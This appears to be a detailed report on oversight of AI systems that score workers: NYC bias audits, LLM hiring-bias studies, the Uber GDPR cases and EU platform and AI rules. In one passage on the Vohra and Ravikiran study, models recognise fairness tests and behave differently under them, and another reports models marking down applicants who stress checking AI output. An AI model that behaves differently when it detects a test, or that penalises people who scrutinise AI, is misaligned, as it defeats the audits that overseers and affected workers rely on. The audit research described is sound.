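
### Whether employees could appeal in the same way

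Wikipedia's editors could find the bot's mistakes because every edit and revert is public. Anyone could compare the two versions of an article and usually see whether the bot had removed vandalism, without understanding its neural network. Employees scored by an AI system rarely see their colleagues' work and scores together, so they cannot tell whether a strange result is part of a pattern. Mistakes are also harder to recognise when a model has marked a report 3 out of 5 for "professional" tone. An employer could help by publishing how many scores people challenge and how many it then changes, and by letting staff representatives inspect a sample of the work.

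Reversing a mistake on Wikipedia takes little effort, because the site keeps the old text and restoring it doesn't affect anyone else's edit. In Houston, the school district said that correcting one teacher's score could change every other teacher's. An employer that ranks its staff, or gives a fixed share of them the lowest grade, has the same problem, because moving one person up may move someone else down. Marking each person against a fixed standard makes individual corrections easier.

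Some consequences are hard to undo even on Wikipedia. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and society, describes how ClueBot NG flags a user after repeated vandalism and an administrator then blocks the account. Employees have far more to lose, because they can lose a bonus or a job over a low score. An error rate that seems tiny for a single edit also matters more when an employer scores the same person repeatedly. If a system wrongly gave good workers a failing score 0.25% of the time, and its errors were independent, a good worker scored every month for ten years would have a 26% chance of getting at least one wrong failing score. Employers could reduce the harm from mistakes by waiting until the deadline for a challenge has passed before letting a score affect anyone's pay or position.

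Employees also take a greater risk when they complain. Karlsen could criticise the bot for days without endangering his income, and other editors argued under pseudonyms. An employee who criticised a system at work for that long would be arguing with the people who decide her pay. She also cannot leave as easily as a volunteer. Wikipedia's editors worried about driving newcomers away because the site depends on unpaid contributors, but an employer whose staff need the job may worry less about losing them.

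The community could also manage with the bot switched off. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied four periods in the first half of 2011 when ClueBot NG stopped working for days or weeks. Bad edits took almost twice as long to revert, but people and other tools eventually dealt with them. A company that has replaced its supervisors with rating software may find it much harder to suspend that software while investigating a complaint.

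Most employees have no equivalent of the approval page or the committee. Their employer buys the evaluator, sets the threshold and hears any complaints, although unions and works councils sometimes bargain over a system before it is introduced. The employer's incentives also differ from its staff's, because it gains from catching more poor work while they suffer much of the harm from false alarms.

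Employers could at least let staff see an evaluator's mistakes before it affects anyone. Karlsen suggested this for ClueBot NG, proposing a longer trial in which the bot would only list the edits it would have reverted. Crispy1989 thought nobody would volunteer to check such a list for an inactive bot. In spring 2026, developers were adding a similar "log-only" option to Automoderator, according to Wikimedia Phabricator (2026). An employer could pay staff to check the scores instead of relying on volunteers.

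## New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain software in hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit in the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, describes the law as the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

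### Who and what the law covers

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law against employers and employment agencies in the city. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the tools the law covers as software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, label, recommendation or ranking. A language model that marks candidates out of 5 fits this definition, but a program that only transcribes their interviews does not.

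For the law to apply, the employer must also rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer bases promotions on a model's score, a manager's opinion and an interview. If the score has 40% of the weight and the others have 30% each, the employer needs an audit. If the score and the manager's opinion have 35% each, the employer doesn't need one, although a low score could still keep someone from being promoted.

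For current employees, the law covers only promotion decisions. An employer can use the same software without an audit to set bonuses or choose whom to dismiss. A performance score falls under the law if it counts heavily enough in a promotion decision, and DCWP advises employers to tell all staff about a tool that produces such scores at least 10 business days before using it.

The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Audits normally use records of real candidates. Several employers can share an audit of the same tool, as long as each one contributes its own records or has never used the tool before. The results may then mostly describe other companies' applicants, and could show little disparity between groups overall even if there is a large one at a single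 company.

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group on the jobs section of its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it, and say which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer may refuse the request unless another law requires it to offer one.

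### Calculating an impact ratio

The main result of the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool recommends 30% of one group and 50% of the group with the highest rate, the first group's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. Auditors calculate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. They do not have to calculate them for age or disability.

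US employers often compare these ratios with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination guidance. A lower ratio suggests that a selection method deserves further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a rejected candidate could use the published figure as evidence.

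Some tools give scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median. DCWP illustrates this with an imaginary employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". The table shows part of the example. The example compares men and women with each other, and it compares the last two groups in the table with all the other combinations of sex and race.

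| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

Only three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median. One more would have raised their ratio from 0.33 to 0.44, so ratios for small groups can change a lot by chance. The example also shows that an employer doesn't have to define "culture fit" or give evidence that people who have it do the job better.

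Comparing groups at the median can also miss differences elsewhere on the scale. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 4%/16%, or 0.25.

### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices (about 3%). By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public audit reports in total.

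These low numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. An employer for which the researchers found no audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool because managers play a large enough part in decisions. It may also have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied.

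Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them. The penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the researchers put at no more than $547,500 a year. Publishing a bad ratio might help start a discrimination case, and losing one can cost far more than the penalty.

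In a review published in December 2025, the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These are only possible breaches because outside reviewers, like the students, have trouble knowing whether the law applied.

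*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports, among other failings, that DCWP handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and did little enforcement on its own initiative. DCWP promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. More inspections would probably help more than better handling of complaints, because people rarely complain about software they don't know an employer used.

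### Changing the name and nothing else

An impact ratio cannot distinguish bias in a tool from a real difference between groups of applicants. If a tool recommends fewer men than women for a teaching job, it may be treating men unfairly, or the women who applied may have more experience. A paired test avoids this problem by changing only one feature of an application and comparing the scores.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues ran such a test on real applications in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). They obtained the CVs and video interviews of 801 people who had applied to teach at a large school district in Texas. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), for a total of 6,408. They changed names, titles and pronouns to fit the group and removed other clues,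 such as the mention of a husband.

Each language model read the job description, a CV and a transcript of the interview. It then summarised the candidate's strengths and weaknesses and rated the person's professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5. Finally, it gave a mark from 1 ("definitely would not hire") to 5 ("definitely would hire"). The first version of the study covered eight models, and the version published in 2025 covered eleven.

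The models rated women slightly above men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly above white ones. Gaebler and colleagues report in their supplementary material that hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, and differed most when only a 5 counted as a pass. Tests on GPT-3.5 gave similar results when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow federal discrimination guidance. Moving the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia also had little effect.

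The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that developers caused the pattern by adjusting the models after initial training to correct biases against women and minorities, but it does not test this explanation. An employer would not want to treat the result as a correction for past discrimination, since a white man who loses a job because of his name has also been treated unfairly.

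A tool could have this kind of bias and still satisfy the four-fifths rule. If it passed 23% of applications with a woman's name and 20% of the same applications with a man's name, the impact ratio would be 0.87, but the paired test would show that the name alone changed the result for at least 3% of the applications.

Paired tests can also miss bias. If an employer removed every name and pronoun before the model read an application, the tool would pass. But the model may still respond to a candidate's dialect or previous jobs, which can be closely linked to race or sex. When Gaebler and colleagues removed the obvious clues, the impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what was left. An auditor therefore needs both paired tests and impact ratios, since each can find problems that the other misses.

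### Results from newer models

A result for one model may not hold for its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited candidates with white names to a phone interview 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

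*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on decisions about hiring, loans and emergency care. None of its 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any measured difference in race or sex.

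The study also shows how easily an audit can fail to measure anything. When a model was given the same application under four names side by side, it ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models nearly always identified it as a fairness test. The researchers got usable rankings only by hiding the comparison among applications of different quality. An employer that tests its evaluator with obvious pairs may therefore learn little about how it treats ordinary work.

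In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models, most of them older, estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. An auditor who looked only at interview decisions would not have found this gap.

### Why a small average gap can mislead

An average gap can be close to zero because individual differences cancel out. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by only 3 percentage points overall, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of them. These figures imply that only the Black-named candidate got an interview in about 2,180 pairs, and only the white-named one in about 1,460. If the two numbers had been equal, the average gap would have been zero, but thousands of results would still have depended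 on the name.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a two-step process. One model summarised each CV eight times, under a different name each time, and another scored the applicant from 1 to 10. When the second model, GPT-4o-mini, saw only the sentence on how well the applicant suited the job, its average scores showed no significant difference by race or sex. But for 14% of the CVs, the highest and lowest of the eight scores were at least two points apart.

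Race and sex may explain little of this. Between 72% and 88% of the summaries whose tone changed sharply with a new name also changed sharply when the researchers reran the same name. An applicant who narrowly missed an interview still received a partly arbitrary score. Employers can check for this cheaply by scoring each piece of work twice and having a person look at those with very different results.

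### What a comparison of groups misses

Mao and colleagues found that language models marked down applicants who stressed checking AI's output. Suppose an employer uses such a model to recommend employees for promotion, and a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women have questioned the company's use of AI. The model recommends 20% of those who have raised questions and 60% of everyone else.

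| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Have questioned AI | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Have not questioned AI | 90 of 150 | 90 of 150 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The model recommends half of the men and half of the women, so the impact ratio is 1.0 and the audit finds nothing wrong. A paired test of names would find nothing either, because changing a name does not change anyone's opinions. But if the auditor compared people by their opinion of AI, the ratio would be 20/60, or 0.33.

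The usual audit would detect the penalty for questioning AI only if it fell more heavily on one group. If half of the women and a tenth of the men had questioned AI, the model would recommend 40% of women and 56% of men, a ratio of 0.71. The employer would then know that women were doing worse but not why. It might adjust women's scores, which would leave the penalty in place.

Keita and colleagues found a preference for male-typed wording in CVs. Their male and female CVs differed in wording as well as name, with terms such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men, and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. In a follow-up test that separated the wording from the name, the male-typed wording raised the salary estimate in every case. A woman could avoid the lower estimate by describing herself differently, but an employer that needs good people managers might not want her to.

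### How to audit an evaluator's values

An audit of values would have to start with a list of the opinions and habits that might affect a score. Discrimination law names the groups that matter for a bias audit, but no law lists the ways people can differ about good work. Staff could suggest features to test, such as working from home, disagreeing with a manager, writing plainly or refusing to work late.

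Asking a model for its opinions is a quick way to find candidates for the list. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to agree or disagree with pairs of opposite statements in 12 languages. All ten preferred remote work to office work, a four-day week to a five-day one, and hiring with AI to hiring by people alone. *BiasLab* calls these "systematic preferences" and reserves the word "bias" for matters such as age and sex, where the law sets a standard. A model that prefers remote work in a questionnaire may still mark office workers fairly, so an auditor would have to test its scores too.

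The best test would use the employer's own past reports or self-assessments. An auditor could take several hundred, make two versions of each that differ in one feature, and have the evaluator score them separately. Gaebler and colleagues found that a model's ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point between runs. With a standard deviation of that size, an auditor would need about 400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points between versions.

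It is harder to change an opinion than a name without also changing the quality of the work, a problem that also affected Mao and colleagues' sceptical CVs. People who know the job would have to read a sample of the pairs and say whether the two versions in each deserve the same mark. If they disagree, the employer needs to clarify its own standard before it can judge the model's.

The auditor should also confirm that the test can detect a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by adding artificial gaps of known size to their data. Their method recovered a large gap almost exactly but could not reliably distinguish the smallest gaps from zero. An employer could do the same by telling the evaluator to deduct half a mark from reports that mention working from home, then checking whether the audit finds the deduction.

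The published results would need to show the average effect of each feature and how often it changed a person's result. The employer could then say which effects it wants. It might, for example, approve of lower scores for late reports but not for criticism of management. Staff who disagreed would at least have a stated preference to challenge. The employer would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

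### State rules for existing employees

Some states regulate more decisions about current staff than New York City does. Their laws are part of the growth in oversight that *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) advises employers to prepare for. Illinois's House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026, covers promotion, discipline, dismissal, selection for training and other terms of employment. It forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups and requires them to tell employees when they use AI for these decisions, but it does not require an audit.

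California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions about employees as well as applicants. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, which makes it less likely that a prompt or score will be gone before anyone can challenge it. Whether an employer tested its software for bias can count for or against the employer in a discrimination case.

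Larger businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with a second set of California rules, from the state's privacy agency. The rules cover software that fully or largely replaces human judgement in decisions such as pay, promotion and dismissal. Employers must give notice before using it, and employees can ask how it reached a result about them. The rules don't apply to an employer if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

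## Ride-hailing drivers and European rights to explanation and human review

An appeal court in Amsterdam had to decide whether Uber's staff had really reviewed the decisions that left several drivers without work. The drivers relied on the GDPR, the privacy law under which France's regulator fined Amazon. Unlike the constitutional rights of Houston's teachers, the GDPR binds private companies, and it protects freelancers as well as employees.

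### The decisions that drivers challenged

The British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data, backed the drivers in three linked cases against Uber and Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, four drivers challenged their dismissal by Uber, six wanted data from Uber and three wanted data from Ola. Nearly all of them worked in the UK, but Uber runs its European business from Amsterdam.

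The companies' software made many decisions that a taxi firm's manager might once have made. It matched drivers with passengers, set fares and averaged customers' ratings. Ola's software also gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, and had deducted money from one driver's pay. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud, which the union calls "robo-firing". *Uber judgment*, an account of the dismissal case by the law firm BDK Advokati, notes that in its messages Uber did not tell three of the four drivers what they had done wrong.

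Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, and can get some of it in a form that other software can read. They also have a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract makes these decisions necessary, but even then the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Anyone subject to such a decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

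### Why two reviewers were not enough

Uber's fraud software used dozens of rules to look for suspicious behaviour. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków then investigated each case, and that two of its members had to agree before it closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the district court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found the human involvement meaningful.

In April 2023, the appeal court found that Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and it saw no sign that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that Uber could not give examples or figures for cases where the team had talked to a blocked driver before making a final decision. The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by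 Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side. It therefore treated the three dismissals as fully automated and found that Uber had broken the law.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible. An interview is easy to prove, but a company could hold one and ignore everything the driver says. Uber could have offered better evidence by showing how often its reviewers cleared drivers the software had flagged.

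### Factors, weights and trade secrets

The court ordered the companies to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the weight of each factor "at an aggregate level". Metikoš's commentary on the three judgments, *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), stresses that the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies also had to hand over drivers' personal data in a usable electronic format, and WageIndicator reports that a PDF was not enough.

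A driver needs both the weights behind her score and her trip records. Suppose she learns that detours make up half of her fraud score. She then knows what to look into, but not which trips the software counted as detours. If her trip records show that 12 of the 15 longest detours happened while a bridge was closed, she can answer the accusation. Without the weights, she might have spent her time defending her cancelled trips.

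Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people get around their fraud checks. The court replied that the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information, so refusing to give any was neither necessary nor proportionate. Unlike SAS in Houston, Uber and Ola had to explain their software themselves.

The court held that a company must explain the logic only of fully automated decisions. Because the court accepted that a person was involved in the fourth driver's dismissal, that driver had no right to the explanation that the other three received. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision even when a person makes it, and prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

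Later rulings by the EU's Court of Justice strengthen these rights. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a performance score that a manager almost always follows might count as one too. In February 2025, the court added that giving someone a complicated formula does not count as explaining the decision. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

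### Uber's response and the regulator's fines

In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers everything the appeal court had ordered, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had told them more about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about how the software had reached its part of the decision. It also argued again that the decisions were not automated. By then it owed the drivers €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The judge refused to cap the penalty and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about how it makes money. A company of Uber's size may be willing to pay €4,000 a day to keep a formula secret.

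The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, can impose much larger penalties. In December 2023, it fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly. In its decision, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), it objected that Uber gave drivers its guidance notes only in English and answered access requests in a form that was not easily accessible.

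In August 2026, the same authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) traces the case to a complaint that a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The authority found that, without human involvement, Uber had suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. Customers supplied the ratings and Uber chose the cut-off, but nobody checked whether individual drivers deserved their low ratings.

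Uber plans to appeal. It told Sterling of Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said only 126 in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the other years between 2018 and 2022 and everyone suspended for suspected fraud. It also amounts to only about ten cases a month across Europe, so human review would probably have cost little.

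### What drivers learned from their data

Uber typically answers an access request with 40 to 45 files, which few drivers could make sense of alone. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) combined the files that 258 UK drivers had volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked with drivers and organisers for two years and held a session with 15 drivers to help decide what to measure.

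Uber and Ola had tried to stop drivers from pooling data like this. In the 2021 cases, they argued that the drivers were abusing their right of access to build a database that would help them in court and in bargaining. The court answered that people do not, in principle, have to justify a request, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. In November 2025, the European Commission took up a version of the companies' argument, proposing to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Such a rule could make a study like this one much harder, depending on how courts interpret "abuse".

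Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023, it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. Since December 2024, Uber has shown them its average share for the week.

A weekly average can hide large differences in Uber's share of individual fares. Suppose a driver completes two trips in a week. On the first, the passenger pays £20 and Uber keeps £10, or 50%. On the second, the passenger pays £40 and Uber keeps £5, or 12.5%. Uber's share for the week is £15 out of £60, which matches the old 25%, so Uber can truthfully report a stable average to the driver even though it kept half of one fare.

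The pooled files also showed that Uber's median share rose in the year after dynamic pricing began, reaching 50% on some trips. Passengers paid more, but most drivers earned less per hour, though a small number earned more. Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs, and past trips became poor predictors of the pay for similar ones.

The hourly figures depend on what counts as work. Uber counts only the time drivers spend carrying passengers or going to collect them. A UK employment tribunal also counted the time they spend logged in and available, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2021. If a driver is logged in for ten hours, works six of them by Uber's definition and earns £120, she makes £20 an hour on Uber's count and £12 on the tribunal's. Binns and colleagues found that average hourly pay fell after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, even by Uber's definition.

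These drivers had all approached a campaigning organisation, so people with complaints were probably over-represented. Comparing pay before and after 2023 also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same trips. The study's evidence on Uber's share of fares is stronger, because those figures came from the company's own records.

Access requests have also supplied evidence for a much larger lawsuit. A foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange filed a collective claim in Amsterdam in 2026, arguing that Uber unlawfully lets software set pay and allocate rides. The claim concerns about 241,000 drivers, according to Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The foundation's court summary, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites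 preliminary estimates that it commissioned from the consultancy Oxera:

| Drivers in the dataset | Share who lost income | Average loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 48% | €7,508 |
| United Kingdom | 66.7% | £5,337 |

According to these figures, which come from the side seeking damages, just over half of the Dutch drivers did not lose income. The pricing system may therefore have moved money from some drivers to others, as well as from drivers to Uber.

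The two sides also disagree about whether Uber tailors pay to each driver. Mohammed Shirwa, who drives in Rotterdam, told the newspaper that the algorithm learns "what you are willing to accept". Uber denies adjusting offers to a driver's past behaviour and says dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in 2023 that Uber could improve at "targeting of different trips to different drivers", but he could have meant choosing who gets a trip without changing the pay. Settling the question would require comparing what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip at the same moment, including offers they declined.

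### The Platform Work Directive as a procedure

The drivers spent years in court to get their explanations. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets out steps that platforms must take even if no one sues. The directive presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, but its main rules on automated systems also protect the self-employed.

| When | What the platform must do |
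|---|---|
| By a person's first working day | Explain in writing which systems monitor or make decisions about them, the main factors and how much each counts |
| Before changing a system | Give updated information if the change affects working conditions or monitoring |
| When it restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses payment | Give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect |
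| When a person requests a review | Reply in writing, with specific reasons, within two weeks |
| At least every two years | Evaluate the effects of its automated decisions, with workers' representatives involved |

A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform has to employ enough people to oversee its systems, and they need the training and authority to overrule the software. It may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. If a decision violated someone's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

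The duty to explain covers decisions that software supports as well as those it makes alone. A platform can therefore no longer avoid giving reasons by showing that a person took part, as happened with Uber's fourth driver.

A platform that suspects an account has been stolen has reason to act quickly, even at night, because waiting for a human reviewer gives a fraudster more time. But it can employ reviewers overnight, and mistaken suspensions seem to be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared.

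The directive also limits the personal data that platforms may collect and use. Their automated systems may not process data about a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives. They may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or take part in collective action, or to infer characteristics such as ethnicity, migration status, health, religion or sexual orientation. They also may not identify people by matching their biometric data against a database.

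Workers' representatives receive more detailed information than individual workers do, and platforms must consult their employees' representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing them. The representatives can choose an expert to help them examine a system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's fees if they are proportionate. An expert could have found the problem in a Deliveroo system that a court in Bologna ruled unlawful in 2020. The system reduced couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. Couriers who read that it rewarded "reliability" might not have guessed that it penalized them for striking.

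The directive gives workers' representatives a right to be consulted, but not a veto. A platform that explains its factors, consults the representatives and has a person sign each decision can still remove drivers whose ratings fall below 4.6. Workers can use the directive to find out what that standard is and challenge it, but the platform does not have to adopt one they consider fair.

### Four countries on time

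A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law before a driver can use it against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) cites a count by the news site EUobserver, according to which only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive.

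The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The French labour minister had already said that France would be late. Around 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them still have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

The European Commission can take governments to the Court of Justice if they are late in putting a directive into national law. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delays over a directive on whistleblowers. Simet and Bacciarelli want the Commission to open proceedings promptly against governments that are late with the Platform Work Directive. On its overview page, *Future of Work in Europe*, the Commission describes this directive as creating the EU's first duties of algorithmic transparency.

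### Employees who do not work for platforms

The directive does not cover an office worker whose employer scores her emails. She has the same GDPR rights as the Uber drivers, and the EU's AI Act will add some protection. The Act classes software as "high-risk" if it is intended for recruiting, promoting or dismissing people, evaluating their performance, or assigning tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. It exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, so a tool that scores individual employees would normally count as high-risk.

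The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must tell staff and their representatives before using it at work, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. An employee who suffers a serious adverse decision can ask what part the system played in it and the main reasons for it. An employer that turns a general chatbot into an appraisal tool may also take on the developer's duties, which most managers who paste staff details into public chatbots probably don't expect.

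These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The Commission argued for the delay on the grounds that companies did not yet have the technical standards they need to comply. Employers are already using the software, and employees will meanwhile go without the required notices and explanations.

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Commission reads it as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. An employer therefore may not use software that detects irritation in a call-centre worker's voice, but may still use a language model that marks down her written replies for sounding irritated, as far as this ban is concerned. The ban for platforms is wider and covers any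 personal data about a worker's emotional state.

Even after 2027, an employee outside the platform economy will have fewer rights than a courier in a country that has implemented the directive. Unlike the directive, the AI Act does not set a two-week deadline for reviewing a decision, require a human to decide every dismissal or oblige large employers to pay for an expert. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces that would require a person to decide matters such as dismissal and pay. The same month, the Commission began consulting employers and unions on a possible "Quality Jobs Act", including on algorithmic management.

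Employers' groups, including BusinessEurope, argue that the GDPR and the AI Act already cover these systems and that another law would add cost and confusion. The two laws do overlap, since an employer could owe an employee explanations of the same score under both. But an employer can comply with both and still take months to reconsider a low score, and it may have paid the year's bonuses by then.

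## Monitoring systems negotiated with unions and works councils

A union contract can set deadlines that the GDPR and the AI Act leave out. At one US telecoms company, a supervisor who monitors a call has to tell the employee and give her feedback by the end of that day. The rule comes from a 2012 agreement described in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021), a study of unionised call centres. The union there first negotiated protections after the company began recording calls and screens in the 1980s.

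### From eight calls a month to all of them

Supervisors traditionally score a sample of calls. They sit beside an agent, listen remotely or play back a recording, and compare what they hear with the company's standards. At one company in the study, management can use only eight monitored calls a month for anything that might lead to discipline. Another company's contract caps observations at 30 a year.

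Software can now score every call by transcribing the recording with speech recognition and using a language model to mark the transcript against a rubric. The rubric might cover whether the agent checked the customer's identity, followed the script, solved the problem and showed empathy. Other software analyses the sound of the voice. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) reports that employers use speech and sentiment analysis to check whether agents keep to scripts, evaluate service quality and coach agents during calls.

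Monitoring every call changes what a manager can prove. Under many union contracts, an employer needs "just cause" to dismiss someone. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), an interview, Sean O'Brady of McMaster University explains that a union could once answer a complaint about a bad call by pointing to the employee's good statistics over the past year. Now a manager who wants to dismiss an employee, perhaps for complaining or taking a lot of leave, can use transcripts made by language models to find every error the employee makes. O'Brady says the arbitrators who settle such disputes often do not see this evidence as targeted.

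Suppose an agent takes 1,000 calls a month and makes a mistake in 2% of them. A manager who listens to eight random calls has about a 15% chance of hearing at least one of the 20 mistakes. A model that reads every call could list all 20, but if it also wrongly flagged 1% of the good calls, the list would include about ten false ones. A colleague who makes half as many mistakes would still have ten real mistakes on her list. An arbitrator therefore needs to know everyone's error rate before deciding whether one person's list is unusual.

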